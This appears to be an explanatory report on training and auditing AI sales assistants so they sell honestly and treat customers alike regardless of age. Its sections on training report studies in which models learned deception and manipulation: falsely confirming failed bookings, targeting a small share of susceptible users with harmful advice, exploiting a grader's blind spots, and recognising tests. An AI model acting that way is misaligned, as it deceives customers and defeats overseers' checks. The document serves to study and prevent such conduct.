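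Telling everyone once costs the shop money in the laptop example, because a pitch to a younger shopper brings in $9 on average and costs $12 in annoyance. But the annoyance depends on how the assistant makes the offer. If an offer sold as well as the pitch and cost less than $9 in annoyance, the shop would profit from telling younger shoppers too and would no longer have a reason to choose its audience by age. Suppose one plain sentence costs $4 in annoyance and sells half as many plans as the full pitch, so that 15% of older shoppers and 6% of the others accept. Telling all 1,000 shoppers then earns about $2,190, not far below the $2,625 from the age-based policy, and nobody has to sit through a full pitch.

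## Training an assistant to follow the rules

A developer who rewards an assistant only for completed sales teaches it none of these rules. The training software has the assistant chat with many customers, real or simulated, and scores each chat 1 for a sale and 0 for anything else. In the simplest method, known as policy gradient, each reply then changes the model in proportion to

(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

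Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the assistant's reply, and π(y | x) is the probability that the assistant gives that reply. ∇ log π(y | x) is the change to the model that would make the reply more likely. *r* is the reward, and *b* is the average reward for replies at that point. Training makes a reply more common if its reward is above average and rarer if it is below.

The formula has no term for the customer's age, but *x* includes everything the customer has typed. Suppose the assistant alternates between a plain sentence, "The plan covers spills and drops," and an alarming question, "How would you manage if it broke tomorrow?" Worried customers buy 20% of the time after the sentence and 45% after the question. Calm customers, who find the question pushy, buy 12% of the time after the sentence and 8% after the question. Training therefore makes the question more common with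 worried customers and rarer with calm ones. If 40% of older shoppers sound worried and 10% of younger ones do, older shoppers eventually hear the question four times as often.

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar sorting in a simulation. The seller had three products, three buyers and seven messages to divide among them. It was rewarded for the profit it made, with no separate reward for matching products to buyers. Before training, 54% of the products it sold went to the buyer who valued them most, and afterwards 69% did. The trained seller closed slightly fewer deals but captured more than twice as much of the available margin. Finding the buyer who values a product most can be good service, but a seller can use the same skill to find the buyer who is easiest to frighten.

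An assistant can learn to sell over budget without any change to the model. Kim and colleagues gave their sales agent a memory of conversations in which customers had accepted something over budget. For each new customer, the agent looked up the most similar past customers and reused what had worked on them. More of its sales then went over budget.

### Models trained for sales became less truthful

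In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained each model on the winners. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then compared pitches for new products with the product descriptions. One trained model claimed a watch case was silicone, which the description didn't mention.

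The paper's best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training. The 6.3% increase means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of the total, about three more in every 1,000. El and Zou ran the deception check three times, and in two of the runs the original and trained models had identical rates.

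A rerun in which the simulated customers had demographic profiles instead of biographies gives stronger evidence that training for sales can make a model somewhat less truthful. The second version of the training raised Llama's rate of inaccurate pitches from 2.44% to 3.58%, and all three checks showed an increase, though the great majority of its pitches remained accurate. The sales gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

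Later work is mixed. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to increase its own bargaining profit. When the model acted as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, and in one version the average price was more than the product was worth to the buyer. But *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which introduced the KnownLieBench test, found that training had no clear effect on lying. Its customer-service agents had a business reason to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of these chats before it was trained on chats that ended the way the company wanted, and in 52% afterward. Only 10% of the original chats had ended that way, so the model had few examples to learn from.

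### Learning to target 2% of users

An average rate of dishonesty may not show which users get the dishonest replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Within a few rounds, the model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users who couldn't see the error rated that reply highly.

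The researchers then set up therapy-like chats in which only some users were open to manipulation. These users approved when the assistant encouraged something harmful, such as drug use, while the others marked it down. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them without that hint. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

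The users were simulated, and encouraging drug use is far worse than overselling a warranty. But a reward for sales has the same structure, since the assistant receives it only when a customer gives in. Some current models decline to target vulnerable customers, and the experiment suggests that further training on sales could gradually remove that restraint.

### Grading conversations by written principles

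One remedy is to have a model apply written rules to its own training data. Anthropic published an early version in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. For a sales assistant, it could work like this:

1. The developer writes principles, such as "Recommend the plan only if a breakdown would cost this customer much more than the repair."
2. A model generates thousands of sales conversations, including awkward ones in which the customer is anxious, short of money or asks to be told what to buy.
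3. The model criticises each sales reply against the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the assistant on the rewritten replies.
4. A grading model compares pairs of new replies, and its preferences become the reward for further training.

This method requires few human labels, but people still have to check a sample of the grades. The assistant can exploit the grader's blind spots. For example, if it pitches a product because of a customer's age but gives an acceptable reason, a grader reading only that chat will find nothing wrong.

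Williams and colleagues tried a related method. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful chats from the training data, in one version by having it apply a list of principles. The filters often reduced harm, but none worked reliably. In the booking chats, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming a booking was complete, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They improved the model's scores on safety tests, though, so a developer might have thought the problem was solved.

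In KnownLieBench, training Llama on chats in which customers received what they were owed modestly reduced its rate of lying, from 51% to 40%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied in the same test. Their developers both train on written principles, but the models have also had many other kinds of training, so the comparison can't show which kind made them honest.

### A reward with penalties

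A developer can also keep the reward for sales and subtract for sales that shouldn't have happened. For every 1,000 shoppers, the laptop shop's reward could be

R = 75S − 12P − λU − μD

*S* is the number of plans sold, each with a margin of $75. *P* is the number of pitches, including repeats, and each costs $12 in annoyance. *U* is the number of plans sold to people they don't suit, and λ is the penalty for each one. *D* is the gap in pitch rates between older and younger shoppers, in percentage points, and μ is the penalty per point.

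As before, 10% of older shoppers and 20% of younger shoppers need the plan. Suppose half of those who need it accept. To match the original acceptance rates of 30% for older shoppers and 12% for younger ones, 27.8% of the older shoppers who don't need the plan must also accept it, compared with 2.5% of the younger shoppers who don't need it. Suppose also that the assistant can find out who needs the plan by asking.

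| | Over 65, need it | Over 65, don't need it | Others, need it | Others, don't need it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 25 | 225 | 150 | 600 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 27.8% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Reward per pitch, no penalties | $25.50 | $8.83 | $25.50 | −$10.13 |
| Reward per pitch, λ = $75 | $25.50 | −$12.00 | $25.50 | −$12.00 |

With no penalties, the assistant pitches to everyone who needs the plan and also to the 225 older shoppers who don't. Pitching to a group that doesn't need the plan becomes unprofitable only when λ, the penalty for an unsuitable sale, exceeds 75 − 12/*p*, where *p* is the fraction of the group who accept. That threshold is about $32 for these older shoppers, but $60 for a more easily persuaded group in which 80% accept. Setting λ at the full $75 margin protects every group, because an unsuitable sale then earns nothing. If the grader catches only half of the unsuitable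 sales, λ must be $150 to give the same protection.

The penalty backfires if the assistant can't find out who needs the plan. Five in six of its sales to older shoppers are then unsuitable, and any λ above $42 makes it stop pitching altogether, so the 175 shoppers who need the plan never hear about it.

The gap penalty needs even more care. With λ at $75, the assistant pitches to 10% of older shoppers and 20% of the others, so *D* is 10. It could close that gap by pitching to 25 older shoppers who don't need the plan, at a cost of $300, and it will learn to do so if μ is above $30 per point. The developer can prevent this by measuring *D* only among people with the same need. Pitching by need then produces no gap. Pitching to every older shopper who doesn't need the plan, but to no younger shopper who doesn't need it, produces a gap of 100 points. A μ of about $20 per point would stop the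 assistant from doing that even if λ were zero.

Both penalties require the grader to judge who needs the plan, and the gap penalty also requires the ages of at least a sample of customers. If the grader mistakes older shoppers' eagerness to buy for need, neither penalty works. The assistant can encourage this mistake by asking a leading question such as "Would it be inconvenient if your laptop broke?", to which nearly everyone says yes.

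Penalties work on breaches that a program can check. Liu and colleagues deducted one point, the most the seller could earn, whenever it broke a rule such as never quoting a price below cost. The share of negotiations with a breach fell from 43.3% to 1.3%. Some sales tactics are almost as easy to count. *IB-RL* (2026), which concerns agents for strategic dialogue, scores telesales behaviour with a fixed table that deducts points for faking urgency or making the same push in three or more turns without adding anything new. Suitability is much harder to score. The weight given to each reward also matters. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), which covers training industrial sales agents, warns that if a developer simply adds rewards together, a large reward for the final sale can drown out smaller signals about how the agent behaved.

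### Rewards that arrive after the sale

On the day of the sale, a plan the customer will regret looks the same as one they will be glad to have, so a developer can score the chat again a month or two later and lower the score for a return, cancellation or complaint. This only works if the operator can link each chat to later orders, which many operators can't do. Only 17.4% of the conversations Tannenbaum used to train his company's agent had a recorded outcome.

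The delay in training on later outcomes is manageable. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a model that ranks sales leads and learns each month from which leads bought something within 30 days. But that outcome is still a sale, so waiting for it doesn't protect anyone from a bad sale.

Cancellations are a poor training signal for warranty sales, because a buyer who misjudged the odds of needing the warranty usually never finds out. An assistant that loses points for cancellations might learn to target customers who don't check their statements, or to keep reassuring buyers until the refund period ends. The shop would learn more by contacting a random 5% of buyers, telling them the true odds and offering a full refund. People who still want the plan probably had a good reason to buy it. Since the shop contacts only one buyer in 20, the trainer can count each refund 20 times. The shop must send the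 message itself, because an assistant that wrote it could learn to make the refund sound unwise.

Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed a faster method in 2025, in which raters see a simulated outcome of the assistant's advice before they score the advice. In simulated consultations, including some about shopping, this method aligned models with users' interests better than immediate ratings did. For a warranty, the simulation would have to use the true failure rate, or the simulated outcome would reproduce the customer's mistake.

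### Pairs that differ in one trait

A developer can teach an assistant to disregard a trait with pairs of conversations that differ only in that trait. In one version the customer mentions being 71, and in the other 34. Everything else is identical, including what the customer uses the laptop for. Training then adds a penalty for

|P(pitch | x) − P(pitch | x′)|

where *x* and *x′* are the two conversations. The penalty is zero when the assistant is equally likely to pitch in both.

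A model can easily write these pairs, but people have to check that the right response is the same for both customers in each pair. The price of travel insurance, for example, should differ with age. The training set also needs pairs in which the customers' needs differ and the response should change, such as one customer who can borrow a spare laptop and one who can't. Otherwise the assistant may learn to ignore everything customers say about themselves.

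Pairs can also cover customers' weaknesses. A customer who mentions being too anxious to think clearly should get the same sales content as one who doesn't, though the tone can be kinder. The model that learned to target 2% of users would have failed this comparison, because it gave opposite advice to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for their character.

An assistant can treat two customers the same in its first reply and differently later, so the paired conversations should continue past a refusal. Changing only the customer's stated age also doesn't remove proxies, because the assistant can still treat a question about phone support as a sign of age. In 2019, Google researchers used paired sentences to make a classifier of toxic comments less sensitive to which identity group a comment mentioned. That result is encouraging, but a classifier produces one score,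 while a sales assistant can vary what it says over a whole conversation.

### Instructions instead of training

Writing rules into the operator's instructions takes little effort and has an immediate effect. Instructions can change how a model behaves. In KnownLieBench, the models almost never lied when instructed to follow policy. When the instructions included a business reason to deny the customer's claim but didn't mention lying, the models lied in about a quarter of chats on average. An explicit order to deceive raised that to 69%.

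Instructions to behave well work less well when the assistant also has a sales goal. El and Zou's models misrepresented products despite being told to be truthful. In the flight-booking tests, telling models to act in the customer's interest only partly reduced how often they recommended the sponsor's flight.

Instructions work better against specific, obvious abuses. In the trial on 100 live websites, Tannenbaum compared his specially trained agent with GPT-5.2, which relied on instructions and an output filter. Auditors found banned pressure tactics, such as false urgency, in 0.05% of GPT-5.2's messages and 0.01% of the trained agent's. They found unsupported claims in 0.56% and 0.15%, respectively. An operator that mainly wants to prevent fake deadlines may therefore not need to train a model. However, this kind of filter would not detect that an assistant brings up the plan more often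 with older customers.

### Whether a constrained assistant sells less

Operators may object that each of these remedies reduces their sales. The best direct evidence is Tannenbaum's comparison on SalesLLM, a benchmark from Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sell More, Play Less*. Its simulated customers range from cooperative to hostile. Half of the 10-point score is the customer's intention to buy at the end, and the other half is selling skill, such as finding out what the customer needs and answering objections.

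Tannenbaum trained one version of his agent with the examples that teach it limits, 34,000 in all, and one version without them.

| | With limits | Without limits |
|---|---|---|
| SalesLLM score | 7.01 | 7.13 |
| *SmartSalesBench* score | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Store-policy and account tasks completed | 73% | 58% |

The difference on SalesLLM is within the margin of error, and the version with limits still scored slightly higher than human sellers with at least five years of experience (6.88). In the live trial, the trained agent asked about needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, and 21.6% more of its chats led to a purchase, booking or lead. The questions may not have caused the extra sales, but they evidently didn't prevent them. Tannenbaum's company sells this agent. The limits covered honesty rather than suitability or equal treatment.

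Benchmarks of selling skill can't settle the question for suitability, because they count a justified refusal to sell as a failure. SalesLLM gives the seller 10 points for intention when the customer clearly intends to buy, and 6 when the customer has no intention of buying. An assistant that correctly advises against a purchase therefore loses two points from its final score, far more than it loses by following the limits on honesty. The over-budget measure that Kim and colleagues used even rewards overspending. A developer who chose a model by either score would tend to reject the more careful model.

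In the laptop example, an assistant that can find out who needs the plan earns about $4,460 per 1,000 shoppers by pitching only to them, but $6,450 by also pitching to the older shoppers who don't need it. Suitability might therefore cost the shop almost $2,000 per 1,000 shoppers, all of which would have come from selling the plan to people who don't need it.

The loss would be much greater for products whose sales depend mostly on customers misjudging the odds, such as the warranties Abito and Salant studied. An operator selling such products is right to expect an honest assistant to sell far less.

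## Testing whether the assistant follows the rules

To find out whether its assistant follows a rule, an operator has to compare how the assistant treats different customers, because sales figures don't show this. In a matched-pair audit, a tester sends two requests that differ in one trait and compares the responses. Ayres and Siegelman did much the same with human testers at car dealerships. An assistant is easier to audit than a dealership because the tester can run thousands of conversations and switch off the sales goal.

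For the laptop shop, an audit could go like this:

1. Choose one rule and write down in advance what would break it. For example, age must not change how the assistant sells the protection plan to customers with the same needs, and a gap of five percentage points counts as a failure.
2. Write several hundred customer messages covering ordinary situations, and make two versions of each that differ only in age.
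3. Run both versions through the complete assistant, with the shop's instructions, catalogue and tools. Then run them again without the sales goal.
4. Score each conversation without looking at which version it came from.
5. Compare the two versions on each score separately.

The runs without a sales goal show whether that goal causes a gap between customer groups. If the assistant favours one age group even in these runs, the cause is probably the model or the catalogue. If it does so only when given the goal, the goal is the cause.

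The tester should use the same chat window as customers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most research relies on queries written by researchers and on direct access to the model, which can miss whatever the shop has added. The tester also shouldn't rely on the assistant's explanations. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) cites an audit in which a chatbot recommended different universities and neighbourhoods depending on the user's identity and gave explanations that obscured the difference.

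### Stating a trait or implying it

A test message can state a trait outright ("I'm 71") or imply it through a name, a dialect or a circumstance such as living on a pension. Stating the trait is unambiguous, but few customers tell a shop their race. Using a name is more natural, but a name that suggests a race may also suggest a social class, so the tester needs many names for each group.

Dialect can make a large difference to how often an assistant completes a task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to complete retail tasks, such as returning an order, with a GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Success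 rose slightly with age among the white speakers and fell among the black speakers. An audit that varied only age could have missed both trends, so testers should also vary traits in combination.

### Five scores instead of one

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Price quoted | Record the amount after any discount code |
| Product offered | Record which plan the assistant recommends, if any |
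| Pressure in the wording | Look for listed tactics, such as false urgency or shaming |
| Repeated asks | Count the offers made after the customer refuses |
| Information omitted | Check for the price, the length of cover, the exclusions and the right to cancel |

A program can record prices and products and count most of the assistant's repeated requests. A person or a language model has to read the conversation to detect pressure and omissions.

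Adding the five scores together would hide trade-offs. Suppose one assistant asks older customers four times but explains everything, while another asks once and leaves out the exclusions. They could get the same total, although the first needs a limit on repetition and the second needs to disclose more. Gaps can also cancel out, as when older customers get a lower price and more pressure. Choosing weights means deciding how much pressure is acceptable in exchange for a discount. Su and colleagues chose the weights in their sales benchmark to match people's ratings of selling skill, but those ratings don't measure fairness.

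### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose the assistant offers the plan to 20% of younger customers and 25% of older ones. The number of conversations needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two offer rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of detecting a gap when there is none. *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The result is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 conversations per group.

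Halving the gap between two groups' rates roughly quadruples the number of conversations needed to detect it. Detecting a difference between 20% and 40% takes only about 80 conversations per group, but detecting one between 20% and 22.5% takes about 4,190. In simulations by Chang and colleagues, a sales agent succeeded with 50% of female customers and 57% of male customers, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). If the true gap is seven points, a reliable test needs about 790 independent conversations per sex.

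Writing more messages is better than rerunning a few, because repeated runs of the same message add less information. If the tester runs each message *m* times and results for the same message have a correlation of ρ, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 15 runs per message and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4, and 1,090 becomes about 2,600.

Matching reduces the number of conversations needed, because the two versions of a message often get the same response. If the assistant treats them differently in 15% of pairs, about 470 pairs are enough to detect the five-point gap. But testing whether the sales goal widens the gap requires four sets of conversations instead of two, and without matching, each set must be about twice as large.

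A test can find no gap even when one exists. With 1,090 unmatched conversations per group and identical results, the true gap could still be as large as about 3.5 points in either direction.

### False alarms when testing many traits

Comparing five scores across eight traits takes 40 tests. Even if the assistant treats everyone alike, the tester should expect about two false alarms at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

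The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, each gap must be significant at the 0.125% level, which raises the required sample from 1,090 to about 2,300 per group. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Priyanshu and colleagues used, is less strict. The tester ranks the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/40, and reports every result up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps to about 5%. An operator that cares mainly about age and price can also name that comparison in advance and treat the other 39 as leads to investigate.

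### Separating need from age

A shop may have good reason to treat two customers differently, so the audit should vary need as well as age. Suppose the assistant recommends the plan at these rates:

| | Can't work without the laptop | Has a spare laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 71 | 90% | 40% |
| Aged 34 | 88% | 10% |

The difference between the columns is legitimate, because the plan is worth more to someone without a spare. The age gap is 2 points among customers who need the plan and 30 points among those who don't. Averaging the columns would give a gap of 16 points and hide that the assistant is selling the plan to older people who have little use for it.

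The tester should also check that the response changes when the customer's needs change. *PACEShop* (2026), a test for shopping assistants, pairs each query with four customer profiles that differ in things like budget and urgency. The query and the product evidence stay the same, so an assistant that ignores the profile will fail.

One objection to matched pairs is that they may describe unrealistic customers. Changing only a customer's age, for example, could produce a 34-year-old man with a pension and six grandchildren. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that one can't change a person's race and leave the rest of their life the same, because race shapes so much of that life.

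Despite the objection, a matched pair can still show that the assistant is reacting to stated age. If changing "34" to "71" changes the pitch, the assistant is breaking a rule against using age. But pairs that differ only in stated age miss proxies, such as the question about phone support. To catch those, the tester needs to collect realistic messages from each age group, with all their usual differences, and compare customers with the same stated need. If the assistant pitched to everyone who asked about phone support, a few dozen conversations would be enough to reveal the gap between age groups.

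### Language models as judges

Nobody wants to read 2,000 sales chats, so testers usually have a language model score the wording. They check it against people with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters when pressure is rare. If two judges each flag 5% of chats at random, they will agree on 90.5% of all chats. Agreement of 95% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.47.

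Model judges can agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by AI, the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (κ = 0.76). On car-sales conversations, the judge in *Echoing* (2025) found every case that people had found, though a fifth of the cases it flagged were false alarms. But that judge was checking whether agents had lost track of their role, not whether they put sales pressure on customers.

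An operator should check the judge separately on pressure and on omissions, because a good average can hide a bad score on either one. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users with psychosis, found kappas from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the criterion and the judge. People may also disagree about pressure, so the tester should replace a vague question such as "Is this pushy?" with a list of specific tactics. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers looked for five dark patterns in 24 AI-written texts, and their average kappa was 0.39.

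Judging errors also make real gaps harder to see. If a judge catches 80% of pressured chats and wrongly flags 10% of the others, true rates of 20% and 25% in two groups will appear as 24% and 27.5%, and detecting that smaller gap takes about 2,440 conversations per group. Worse, a judge that reads "I'm 71" may be quicker to see pressure, which would create a gap that isn't there. The tester can remove the age before judging, except when the question is whether the assistant exploited something the customer disclosed, because the judge then has to see the disclosure.

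### Conversations that continue after "no"

Testers can count repeated asks only if the conversation continues after a refusal. The simplest way to ensure this is to script the customer to answer every offer with "No thanks, just the laptop." Both versions of the customer then behave identically, but the script soon sounds odd.

A language model can play the customer more flexibly, but this adds another source of bias. If the model plays a 71-year-old woman as hesitant, the assistant may ask her again because she hesitated, not because of her age. The tester can avoid this by adding the age only to the copy of the conversation that the assistant reads.

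Simulated customers are also too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. On an index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

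In a sales test, a simulated customer that stays polite can hide the harm that pressure does. Su and colleagues had a sales agent return to customers who had already declined. When one customer asked for time, the agent responded with a limited-time discount, talk of other buyers and a warning about scarcity. The customer, played by CustomerLM, a simulator trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations, went from polite delay to outright refusal. GPT-4o, when it plays the customer, tends to stay polite under such pressure.

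The choice of simulator can change which assistant looks best. When Su and colleagues scored 15 models with both simulators, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.57 in Chinese and 0.24 in English. Simulated shoppers may also ignore price. In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models almost always read the price tags, but prices didn't affect their choices unless their profile described a shopper on a budget. Researchers who used such shoppers to test for overcharging could wrongly conclude that customers don't object to it.

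Simulators are least reliable for some of the people an audit is meant to protect. Seshadri and colleagues compared an agent's success rates with real and simulated users at each level of task difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Checking the simulator first is sensible but hard to do well. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Of four existing checking methods, two caught six faults, one caught five and one caught none. Some of their combined scores rose when the simulated users approved broken work. The researchers' new method caught all ten faults, but they developed it in response to these failures, and their tasks involved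 making things like web apps, not shopping.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. A simulation can show that a sales assistant asks older customers four times to buy, but only a test with real people can show whether the fourth request makes customers give in.

### Assistants that recognise a test

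An assistant that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from tests or real use. The probability that a model rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked directly, but it doesn't show that they do so unprompted.

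*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs that models recognized they were being tested in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, models with visible reasoning suspected a test in 19% of single-step tasks and 6% of longer ones. Testing a sales assistant in longer conversations may therefore produce more natural behavior as well as more information.

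Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but some models acted unsafely despite suspecting a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Anthropic's own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

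An operator can make its tests harder for the assistant to recognise by building them from real chats. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes taking recent conversations and replacing the old model's reply with one from a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, when the rate of a behaviour later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of challenging prompts. A shop could remove identifying details from old chats, change the customer's age and compare the new replies. This tests only the next reply, because the customer's later messages were responding to the old one.

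### Checks after launch

A passed audit goes out of date when the operator changes the model, the instructions or the catalogue, or lets the assistant learn from new sales. The shop should rerun the audit after each change and log every offer, price and refusal. It can then use the logs to check whether real customers with the same stated needs get the treatment the audit predicted.

The shop could measure the effect of the sales goal by switching it off for a random 2% of customers. If the goal doubles plan sales to older customers but hardly affects sales to younger ones, the shop should read the chats with older customers. Offering the plan to a small random sample of customers of all ages also keeps the shop's acceptance rates up to date.

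Complaints and returns help a shop choose which chats to read, but payouts are more informative for a protection plan. If the plan pays out $60 per younger buyer and $20 per older one, older customers are getting a worse bargain, and the shop should find out what its assistant told them.

### Measuring a gap without knowing who is who

All of these comparisons need customers' ages, which the shop may not have. Collecting them reduces customers' privacy somewhat and gives the shop data it could misuse. The law can also restrict the collection of demographic data. American lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending, and European data protection law gives special protection to data on race and health, though not to age or sex.

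Matched pairs avoid the problem of unknown traits because the customers are invented. When the customers are real, testers often estimate the trait instead. American regulators have estimated race by combining how common a customer's surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the customer's neighbourhood. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used these estimates in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million.

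Estimating customers' ages from where they live can badly misstate the gap between age groups. Suppose the laptop shop serves two towns with equal numbers of customers. In a retirement town, 80% of customers are over 65 and 36% of all customers hear the pitch. In a university town, 20% are over 65 and 24% of all customers hear it. The assistant might be pitching to 40% of older customers and 20% of the others in both towns, a gap of 20 points. Or it might ignore age and pitch to 36% of customers in the retirement town and 24% in the university town. Across both towns, 33.6% of older customers and 26.4% of the others would then hear the pitch, a gap of 7.2 points. The shop's records fit both explanations, so the shop should report a range. Having a language model guess ages from chats could be worse, because the model that Zaman and Garimella tested did so badly with older users.

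Asking a random sample of customers their age is more accurate, if enough of them answer. An outside organisation can hold the answers, match them to the shop's logs and return only group totals, so the assistant never has access to anyone's age.

Customers can also answer without revealing their age for certain. In randomised response, a method from 1965, the customer's device secretly flips a coin. On heads it reports the true answer to "Are you over 65?", and on tails it reports yes or no at random. If 37.5% of the reports are yes, 25 of those percentage points come from random answers. The other 12.5 come from the half of customers whose devices reported the truth, so a quarter of customers are over 65. The shop can repeat the calculation for customers who heard the pitch and those who didn't. In this case, it needs about five times as many answers as it would if it asked directly to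 get the same precision.

### Auditors outside the company

A consumer group can send matched messages without seeing the operator's instructions, and a difference in price or persistence between the replies is evidence regardless of those instructions. The group can't switch off the assistant's sales goal, but if the shop has disclosed which model it uses, the group can send the same messages directly to that model as a rough substitute. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues built can help find exploitative replies.

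Realistic tests are harder for outsiders because, as OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers. OpenAI has looked at a public dataset as a substitute. A consumer group could instead ask volunteers to donate their chats and give their ages, which would supply the missing trait data. But volunteers aren't a random sample, and people who were persuaded without noticing may have no reason to come forward.

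Many shops' terms of use also forbid fake customers. In 2020, a federal court in Washington, D.C. ruled that researchers who break such terms to study online discrimination don't commit a crime under the main American computer-hacking law. The shop can still block a tester's account, and it can do so more easily when the tester needs 1,090 conversations than when the tester needs 80.
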